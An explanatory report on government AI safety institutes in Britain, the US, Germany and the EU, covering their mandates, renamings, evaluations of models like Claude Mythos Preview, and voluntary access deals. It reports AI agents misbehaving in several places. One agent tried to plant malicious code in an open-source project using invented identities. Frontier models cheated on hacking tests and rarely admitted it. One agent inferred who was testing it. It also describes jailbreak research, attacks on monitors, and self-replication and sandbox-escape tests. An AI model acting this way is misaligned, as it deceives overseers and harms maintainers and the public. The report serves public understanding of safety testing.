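# AI safety institutes in the UK, Germany, France and the EU: their mandates, their innovation aims and the US comparison

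## What is a government AI safety institute?

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, researches their risks and advises ministers. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, the same week the United States announced its own. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists eleven such bodies, including Kenya's and the European Union's, in addition to the newest, which Germany opened in Berlin on 31 August 2026. Some use the name "security institute", as Britain's has since February 2025. Their governments also want AI to bring investment and growth, and have disagreed about how much an institute should help with that.

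### The basic terms

These institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a letter, while a narrow one does a single job. Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, is a recent example of a frontier model. In 2026 Germans publicly debated whether attackers could use it against their country's financial system. The frontier changes quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, and found them about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

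That comparison rested on an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In April 2024 the British institute tested the safeguards of publicly available models. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions, got past them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A failure like this is clear evidence of a weakness, but a pass is less conclusive because the tester may not have found the prompt or tools that would bring out a dangerous ability. British ministers acknowledged this limit in the institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), writing that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe.

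Pre-deployment access is permission from a developer to test a model before its release. The British institute had tested at least one frontier model this way by early 2024. The timing matters because a developer can still change or withhold an unreleased model, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model might notice an attempt to shut it down and copy itself to a computer its operators cannot reach. The founding document lists related abilities that testers should look for, such as deceiving human operators and replicating without help. A far smaller incident in July 2026 had some of the same features. Wählisch recounts that an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project while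 under evaluation at the British institute. It invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting the code. The institute's staff had given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. They found the behaviour themselves and disclosed it.

### Why governments wanted their own experts

In 2023 a handful of companies held the most advanced AI models and employed most of the people who understood them. When Ian Hogarth arrived that June to lead the British government's new AI taskforce, the science and technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had paused a PhD to join two months earlier. Hogarth described this in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), where he also argued that without a neutral tester, the companies would be "marking their own homework". Ministers repeated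 that argument for months afterwards.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, went further in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), saying that until then only the developers had tested new models for safety. That was not quite right, because ARC Evals, a non-profit that Hogarth had named, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to check before release whether their systems could replicate and adapt on their own. But there were very few such outsiders, and they could not keep up with the industry.

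A state can also run tests that a non-profit cannot. To judge whether a model would help somebody make a chemical weapon, a tester needs to know a good deal about making one, and governments guard that knowledge. The UK government based much of its case for a public institute on this point. It also argued that a public body might act as a go-between for firms, since competition law and intellectual property concerns can keep them from sharing information with each other.

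Ministers had another motive: the government could start hiring people to measure the risks at once, without committing anyone to a particular rule. In May 2024 Hogarth listed among the tenets of British policy that regulating too early or too broadly can damage innovation, and noted that Britain had not yet introduced a new AI law.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted from a briefing letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. The institute's experts stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, the Prime Minister's Office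 announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In June 2023, before the hiring, the department had one person who could have drafted such a letter. The letter was advice and did not require any company to act.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the institute model to Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Alongside safety research, the taskforce originally had two economic jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, only the safety work moved to the institute, and the economic work stayed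 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023).

The UK launched the institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of frontier AI. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union then met with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral, to discuss testing. France and Germany took part, but China did not. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's summary of the session, records the participants' agreement that frontier models need testing for harmful capabilities before and after deployment. The governments also planned to invest in public testing capacity, though only "depending on their circumstances".

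Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, announced the US institute during the same visit, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The institute was set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that has long written technical standards, and its tasks reflected that work. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department asked it to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and to provide environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks. The US government has since renamed the institute twice.

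Other governments responded with varying warmth. The UK government's press notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, included a promise from Singapore to build testing tools jointly with the new body and a welcome from Japan. Germany contributed a single sentence, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation.

On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, the governments that had joined the Bletchley testing session agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The parties were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They commended the creation of public or government-backed institutions that "facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or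 developing guidance" for AI systems available commercially or to the public.

Because of the "and/or", this description fits a body that only writes guidance as well as one that only runs tests. The leaders named steps that their cooperation "may include", such as exchanging evaluations, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitoring safety incidents. They also declared an ambition to form an international network. They set no budget or deadline and did not mention pre-deployment access. From the outset, they tied safety to economic hopes by calling it a key element of responsible AI innovation.

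The Seoul statement committed governments only to supporting the development of AI safety institutes and nurturing networks between them, which a government could do without having an institute of its own. Germany endorsed the statement in May 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to found an institute until 8 June 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) presents that decision as the fulfilment of the commitment made in Seoul.

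### An early definition

Araujo and colleagues sought a narrower definition than the Seoul wording. In autumn 2024 they examined the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the first wave, and identified what the three had in common. Each was a technical institution inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than for government AI policy as a whole, and none had regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work and informed their research, their contributions to technical standards and their cooperation with other countries.

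According to the brief, this narrowness was a strength because a small group of specialists can keep up with the field in a way that a large bureaucracy cannot. Araujo and colleagues cite some analysts who saw it as a weakness and complained that the institutes might neglect national competitiveness and innovation, or fairness and bias.

The definition is based on only three institutes, and they were less alike than their shared label suggests. Only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations by then. The American institute, with $10 million and about a dozen staff, had mostly published plans, and the Japanese one had said it would do no research and development itself. So the definition largely describes the British institute and what the other two hoped to become. Araujo and colleagues presented it as a simplified snapshot and already saw that France might not fit, because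 it was giving innovation more weight. They wondered whether France would start a second wave of institutes with broader aims. The American institute has since moved in that direction. Wählisch notes that the Trump administration revised the institute's mission in 2025 to put more weight on innovation, competitiveness and national security.

### Institutes and regulators

The institutes in Britain and Germany, at least, still have no regulatory powers. Unlike a regulator, they cannot order a company to do something or fine it for refusing. If testers find that a new model could guide a novice through an attack on a power grid, they can tell the developer and warn ministers, but they cannot make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or hand the model over for more tests. The British institute's founding document states that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for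 release decisions. Three years later, the AI Security Institute repeated this position in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), saying that it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

The European Union, by contrast, regulates artificial intelligence through a law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act and has enforcement powers. It also has an AI safety unit and evaluates models, so it does much of what an institute does. Araujo and colleagues treated it as related to the first wave of institutes but did not count it among them.

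A serious argument for keeping the two roles apart is that developers may give an institute less confidential access to their models if they expect its findings to be used in an enforcement case. Pralle and colleagues make this argument for Germany, whose institute currently draws its staff and expertise from two authorities that have enforcement powers.

Institutes depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. Wählisch points out that an institute which criticises a developer too forcefully may put its future access at risk, while the developer can advertise that a government tested its model without disclosing what the testers found. Araujo and colleagues thought that government status still gave institutes some leverage, since companies that refused to cooperate might face stronger rules later. That leverage proved weak in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading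 American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The institute had no legal means of objecting, because no British law entitles it to see a model.

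## What is the US institute, and how has its purpose changed?

The American institute is a small office inside NIST that has had three names in three years. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. It was given a new mission with the first renaming, but the second followed a presidential order about vocabulary and barely changed that mission.

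### The original institute

NIST specialises in measurement. Testing an AI model is a kind of measurement, and a result is of little use if another laboratory cannot repeat the test and get a similar answer. NIST's guidelines and standards are voluntary, and it has no enforcement role that might discourage companies from showing it a model.

The Commerce Department's original task list included testing standards, environments for studying emerging risks, and help for researchers in addressing known impacts. It also included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, such as a hidden mark showing that a picture came from a model. Most of these tasks were preparation for testing by others, and the announcement put less emphasis on the institute's own experiments than the British government did in its founding document.

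The institute had a small staff and budget, but its consortium had more than 280 members, including the major AI laboratories, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki entry with a machine-written summary.

The institute signed its first formal agreements with developers in August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, though no federal law required them to sign. According to the same wiki entry, the institute also evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart, the two governments' first joint evaluation.

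### Lutnick's reform of June 2025

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) presented the change as a reform under President Trump's direction and confirmed that the centre would remain within the agency.

Lutnick argued that for far too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said these standards would no longer limit innovators. He wanted the centre to evaluate and enhance American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure by national security standards.

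The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, so his complaint about regulation makes more sense as a criticism of the previous administration's wider approach to AI. He did not object to testing itself, and the mission published with his announcement included more testing than the 2023 mission. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduced parts of the new task list. Nearly all of that list remains in the current mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

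| | Tasks in November 2023 | Tasks since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Standards and test environments | Primary contact point in government for testing and joint research; voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Risks | Emerging risks and known impacts | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | None | Assess rivals' systems, their adoption abroad and at home, and their hidden vulnerabilities |
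| Foreign regulation | None | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models; authentication of AI-generated content | Voluntary security guidelines and standards; US "dominance" of international standards |

Because the centre is the contact point for developers, a company that wants the government to check whether its model can help design a pathogen does not have to approach the energy, defence and homeland security departments separately. The centre coordinates with all three and with the intelligence agencies. This role also makes one office responsible for both helping companies to "harness" their systems commercially (the mission's word) and looking for dangers in those systems.

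The centre compares the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, tracks how widely people use foreign ones and assesses the state of international competition. It also searches adversaries' models for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger sets it off. For example, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except users in one country. Several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so American testers can examine them without permission and publish unflattering results without losing access to the next model.

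The task concerning foreign regulation was the most relevant to European governments. The mission names no country or law, but the EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The centre's staff therefore represent the United States in technical discussions with European officials while under instruction to resist at least some of the rules those officials enforce. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, similarly told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to the summary in the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

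### What the reform dropped and what it kept

Most visibly, the department removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, and the word does not appear in the current list of tasks. The list also no longer includes authenticating AI-generated content or the general reference to AI's known impacts.

A less obvious change is in the kinds of risk the centre should examine. Its evaluations of American models are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The examples given are hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, which are all forms of misuse by people, and they don't include loss of control. The mission mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems, although a model from any country could conceal what it was doing. The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so the centre may still study loss of control and covert behaviour in American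 models. It has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations by passing without doing the task the test was designed to measure, for instance by finding the answer online. Testers who missed this would overestimate an agent's ability.

The centre stayed in NIST, still relied on voluntary agreements and continued to work on guidelines and evaluations. When Lutnick made his announcement, Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson saw this as a sign of support from both parties and said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

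A year later, Stanciuc (2026) took the opposite view in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calling the renaming "more than cosmetic". Carson was describing the technical work, most of which did carry over. But the institute's purpose changed, even where its tests stayed the same. In 2023 it had only to help people measure AI's risks, whereas now it also had to help American companies compete and keep foreign rules away from them.

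### The second renaming

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. In it he told federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports, letters and other official communications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued the same day, described the order simply as replacing one term with the other.

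The centre was evidently renamed because its old name contained "AI". The day after the order was signed, NIST edited its general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*. Reuters was using the centre's new name by 12 October, so the name changed within two weeks of the order.

The order uses "superintelligence" (SI) more broadly than researchers, who normally mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Wiley explains that SI covers everything in the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so a spam filter would qualify. The order therefore did not give the centre a new field of work. Existing laws, regulations and contracts still refer to artificial intelligence, but Trump asked Kratsios to propose a new legal definition, which could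 lead to changes in the statutes later.

The mission statement also changed very little. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout and named "NIST staff" instead of its Information Technology Laboratory as the centre's partner on voluntary standards. The name changed more than the order required. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the department also moved innovation ahead of standards and added the word "Advancing". It may have made these changes only to keep the acronym almost the same.

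### Evaluations and agreements

The centre's most recently published model assessments are of Chinese systems. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST's list of recent announcements, and then GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Both assessments fit the centre's role of reporting on international competition.

Technical cooperation with foreign governments has continued despite the centre's duty to guard against foreign regulation. After the 2025 reform, the centre ran a joint exercise with the British institute, and NIST has published findings from the international network of institutes that grew out of the Seoul statement.

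Two of the centre's other agreements are with organisations that do not develop frontier models. It has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. The latter provides for evaluations when the government acquires AI for USAi, a federal AI platform. This could give the centre some practical influence, because developers who may not care about voluntary guidance have a reason to care about a test that affects whether federal agencies use their products.

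Much of the rest of NIST's recent work on AI is guidance. NIST AI 800-3 deals with the statistics of evaluations and recommends that testers state which statistical model they use to analyse results. If an AI system answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, for example, a tester may be reporting its score on those 100 questions or estimating how it would do on all questions of that type, and the estimate is more uncertain. NIST AI 800-4 covers current practice and open problems in monitoring AI systems after their release.

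However, Trump gave other agencies the leading role in the most sensitive testing. On 2 June 2026 he signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners.

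The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design this arrangement. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the centre. That omission roughly fits the centre's mission, which is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. Still, hacking is first on the centre's list of demonstrable risks, and an intelligence agency now has the authority to decide which models deserve the closest look.

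The order keeps access voluntary and expressly rules out requiring a government licence or clearance before release. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied.

### Leadership and independence in 2026

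In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on 20 July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head while keeping that job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

White House officials were becoming more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Kratsios, who also directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months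 earlier. If so, he invited them in about April, before Fall resigned in July, so the White House did not simply step in to fill a vacancy.

In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI "czar". *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that Clayton would lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI.

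Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 8 November 2026). The two requested anonymity to protect current staff. The article also said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer published reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

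Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, the same as when it was founded and about an eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has asked policymakers to increase its funding.

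The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre, and neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement. In a statement, it said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

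The accounts of White House supervision rest on unnamed sources, but they come from two news organisations and include current and former officials, so some such shift probably took place. The centre still formally belongs to NIST. Neither report describes anyone changing or suppressing a finding for political reasons. The worry is that outsiders would have trouble noticing if this happened, because the centre's staff would be answering privately to officials who also promote the industry.

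The centre has still published guidance, however. In mid-October it joined the NSA (2026) and other agencies in issuing guidance on how organisations can prepare for and manage incidents involving AI. On 24 November, about two weeks after the Associated Press article, it published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, and testers can estimate it by comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who attempt it without. Guidance of this kind helps others to run tests, but it does not show the public how a particular model performed. The GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest such result on the centre's page under its new name.

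## How does the UK institute test AI models?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Germany has named as the template for its own institute, publishes far more test results than its American counterpart. AISI's staff give an AI model difficult or dangerous tasks under controlled conditions, count how many it completes and read through the steps it took. They need the developer's permission to test most leading models.

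### Money, staff and place in government

Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government then abolished the department and split its work between two other ministries and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the closing note on the department's official page. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) lists AI policy and dealings with the institute among the Cabinet Office's new responsibilities. The business magazine Raconteur reported that the institute was moving there too. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet shares responsibility for AI. Descriptions of the institute from before the summer still name the old department.

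In June 2026 AISI put its funding at £66 million per financial year. That is likely to rise, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The Treasury did not say how much of this would arrive each year.

The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. It also employs policy, operations and strategy staff. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research.

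Many of the institute's senior staff came from organisations with expertise in AI. As of June 2026, the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, once led OpenAI's governance team and also advised the prime minister on AI. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said that "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" kept her up at night.

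Hiring such people on ordinary government pay would be hard. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by the payroll platform Rise that puts the increase in pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment since 2023 at 45 per cent. They note that the British institute has a more competitive salary structure than the rest of the civil service, and count this among the reasons for its success.

The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing equipment through Britain's AI Research Resource and its programme for exascale supercomputers, the fastest class of machine. The institute shares this equipment with other users, so its value doesn't add to the £66 million. The access is probably most useful for experiments on models the institute runs itself, since developers normally run their closed models on their own servers.

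### From access to results

To evaluate a model, testers first need access to it. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), testers can download them. For a closed model, they need an arrangement with the company. AISI has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

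These arrangements can give testers more access than a paying customer would get. In November 2025 AISI published alignment results for a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers also let AISI turn off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block requests for help with hacking. With the filters off, testers can measure what a model can do, and therefore how much damage would be possible if somebody bypassed the filters or stole the model. They run a separate test with the filters on to measure how hard the filters are to bypass.

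Most of the institute's published results concern hacking, but it also works on chemical and biological misuse, safeguards and loss of control. Two studies from October 2026 dealt with biological risks. In one, testers gave leading coding agents limited information about published biological AI tools and checked whether the agents could rebuild them. If an agent can do so, restricting access to the original tool is less useful. In the other, testers examined protein models whose developers had left hazardous data out of the training material. This worked well as a safeguard and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but it might not survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains a downloaded model further on their own data.

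The institute's specialists test safeguards by trying to break them. In February 2026 they described an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's protections across many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. Another team attacks the monitors that AI companies run internally to catch misbehaviour by their own models.

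Loss of control is harder to test because nobody can safely stage the real event, so the testers measure skills and behaviours that could contribute to it. They have built one set of tasks for the skills a model would need to copy itself, another for breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and a third to see whether a model would sabotage AI safety research if given the chance. A model that fails all of these tasks probably can't escape human control at present, though one that passes some of them might never try to.

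Scoring depends on the task. Some tasks have a single right answer, such as a hidden password, which the model either finds or doesn't. Longer tasks have intermediate steps, so testers can give partial credit. They repeat each task and report an average, since a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. They also have to decide how much computing the model may use, and a score means little without that limit. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and the apparent speed of progress among the most advanced models.

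A model can also get a high score by cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five frontier models it had checked had cheated in its hacking tests, and that few admitted it when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Staff therefore have to read the transcripts, which record step by step what a model wrote and did, using software that picks out passages worth a closer look. The institute has publicly released several of these tools, along with Inspect, the framework it uses to run its evaluations.

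Models may also work out that they are being tested. In April 2026 the institute placed an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, although it doesn't prove that any model has behaved better because it recognised who was testing it.

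The developer can use the test results when making safety decisions, and AISI briefs policymakers across the British government and in allied ones. Some findings reach the prime minister directly. On 30 November, Burnham quoted AISI's briefing to him, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the MP Byrne (2026), he read out a passage about companies that use AI to build their next models. The institute saw evidence that this was speeding up development but said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go. It published the advice at Burnham's request.

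The public learns of results mainly from the institute's website, where some posts come with a full technical paper. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together its findings for the first time, after two years of testing. By then, the safeguards of every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, although they were improving.

### Claude Mythos Preview

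Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its capabilities. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to the model to assess its safety, and it published its evaluation within a week. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

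The first was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, a format that comes from hacking competitions. In each challenge, the player has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The institute sorts its challenges into four levels, from those a technically minded non-expert could solve up to expert ones. The model had five tries at each challenge, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word) on the two hardest levels. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

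This type of challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. To test models on such attacks, the institute had built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Its staff gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

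Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Much of that difference comes from the three complete runs, as the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps. Ten attempts is a small sample, and by a standard statistical calculation, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. The result does show that the model could complete the attack, which was the more important question in April.

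The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment in places like power stations. It got stuck in the network's office IT systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well the model would have handled the industrial part.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has been given access to the network. The test ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. CEPA went well beyond this finding when it wrote that AISI had warned the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

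The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, already runs a certification scheme for these basic measures.

### Harder ranges

Within five weeks, the institute had tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, so completing Cooling Tower at all was the clearer sign of progress.

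In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December it published results from the most difficult, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find a route they did not have in mind.

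| Published (2026) | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 of 32 steps |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | Not solved |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
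| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not solved in any attempt |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model made 12 attempts to hack a simulated network. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. At that price, an attacker could afford to fail many times. But OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would be on for an ordinary user, were off during the test. Thesis9 also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

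Zero Energy therefore meets only part of the objection to the earlier ranges, because it has stronger security controls but still no active defenders. Two models have also solved it on every attempt, so the institute can no longer use it to tell which of them is better or to measure how much a future model improves on both. It will need a harder range almost immediately.

### Why developers cooperate, and when access fails

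A developer that gives AISI an unreleased model takes some risk, because outsiders see a valuable product early and may publish something unflattering about it. In return, skilled attackers who can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyber threats look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards while there is still time to fix them. Customers and other governments are also more likely to believe AISI's results than the company's own. CEPA observes that governments do not want to rely on companies' claims or on classified assessments from Washington.

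The prospect of a law may also help. Narayan said in October 2026 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In the same speech he described Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. With AI, the British government has so far started with the experts, and it has more than a hundred of them but no law that entitles them to inspect anything.

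This arrangement worked well for Mythos Preview, but access became less dependable during 2026. In August, Pralle and colleagues cited recent reporting on the British institute as a sign that access before release can be hard to obtain, whatever an institute's legal form. In September, American developers withheld new models from the institute for 17 days at the White House's request. The companies had not fallen out with the institute, which suggests that good relations with developers are not enough to secure access. The US government has far more influence over these companies than Britain does.

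Voluntary access also affects which models the public can compare. The first Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI says it expects to test other laboratories' models. Until it does, nobody outside those laboratories can tell whether OpenAI's models are better at this kind of hacking than theirs.

On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also said he would open up AISI's capabilities to other countries. These requests and offers don't give AISI a right to access models, although companies will find a prime minister's personal request harder to ignore than an official's.

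### The July 2026 incident

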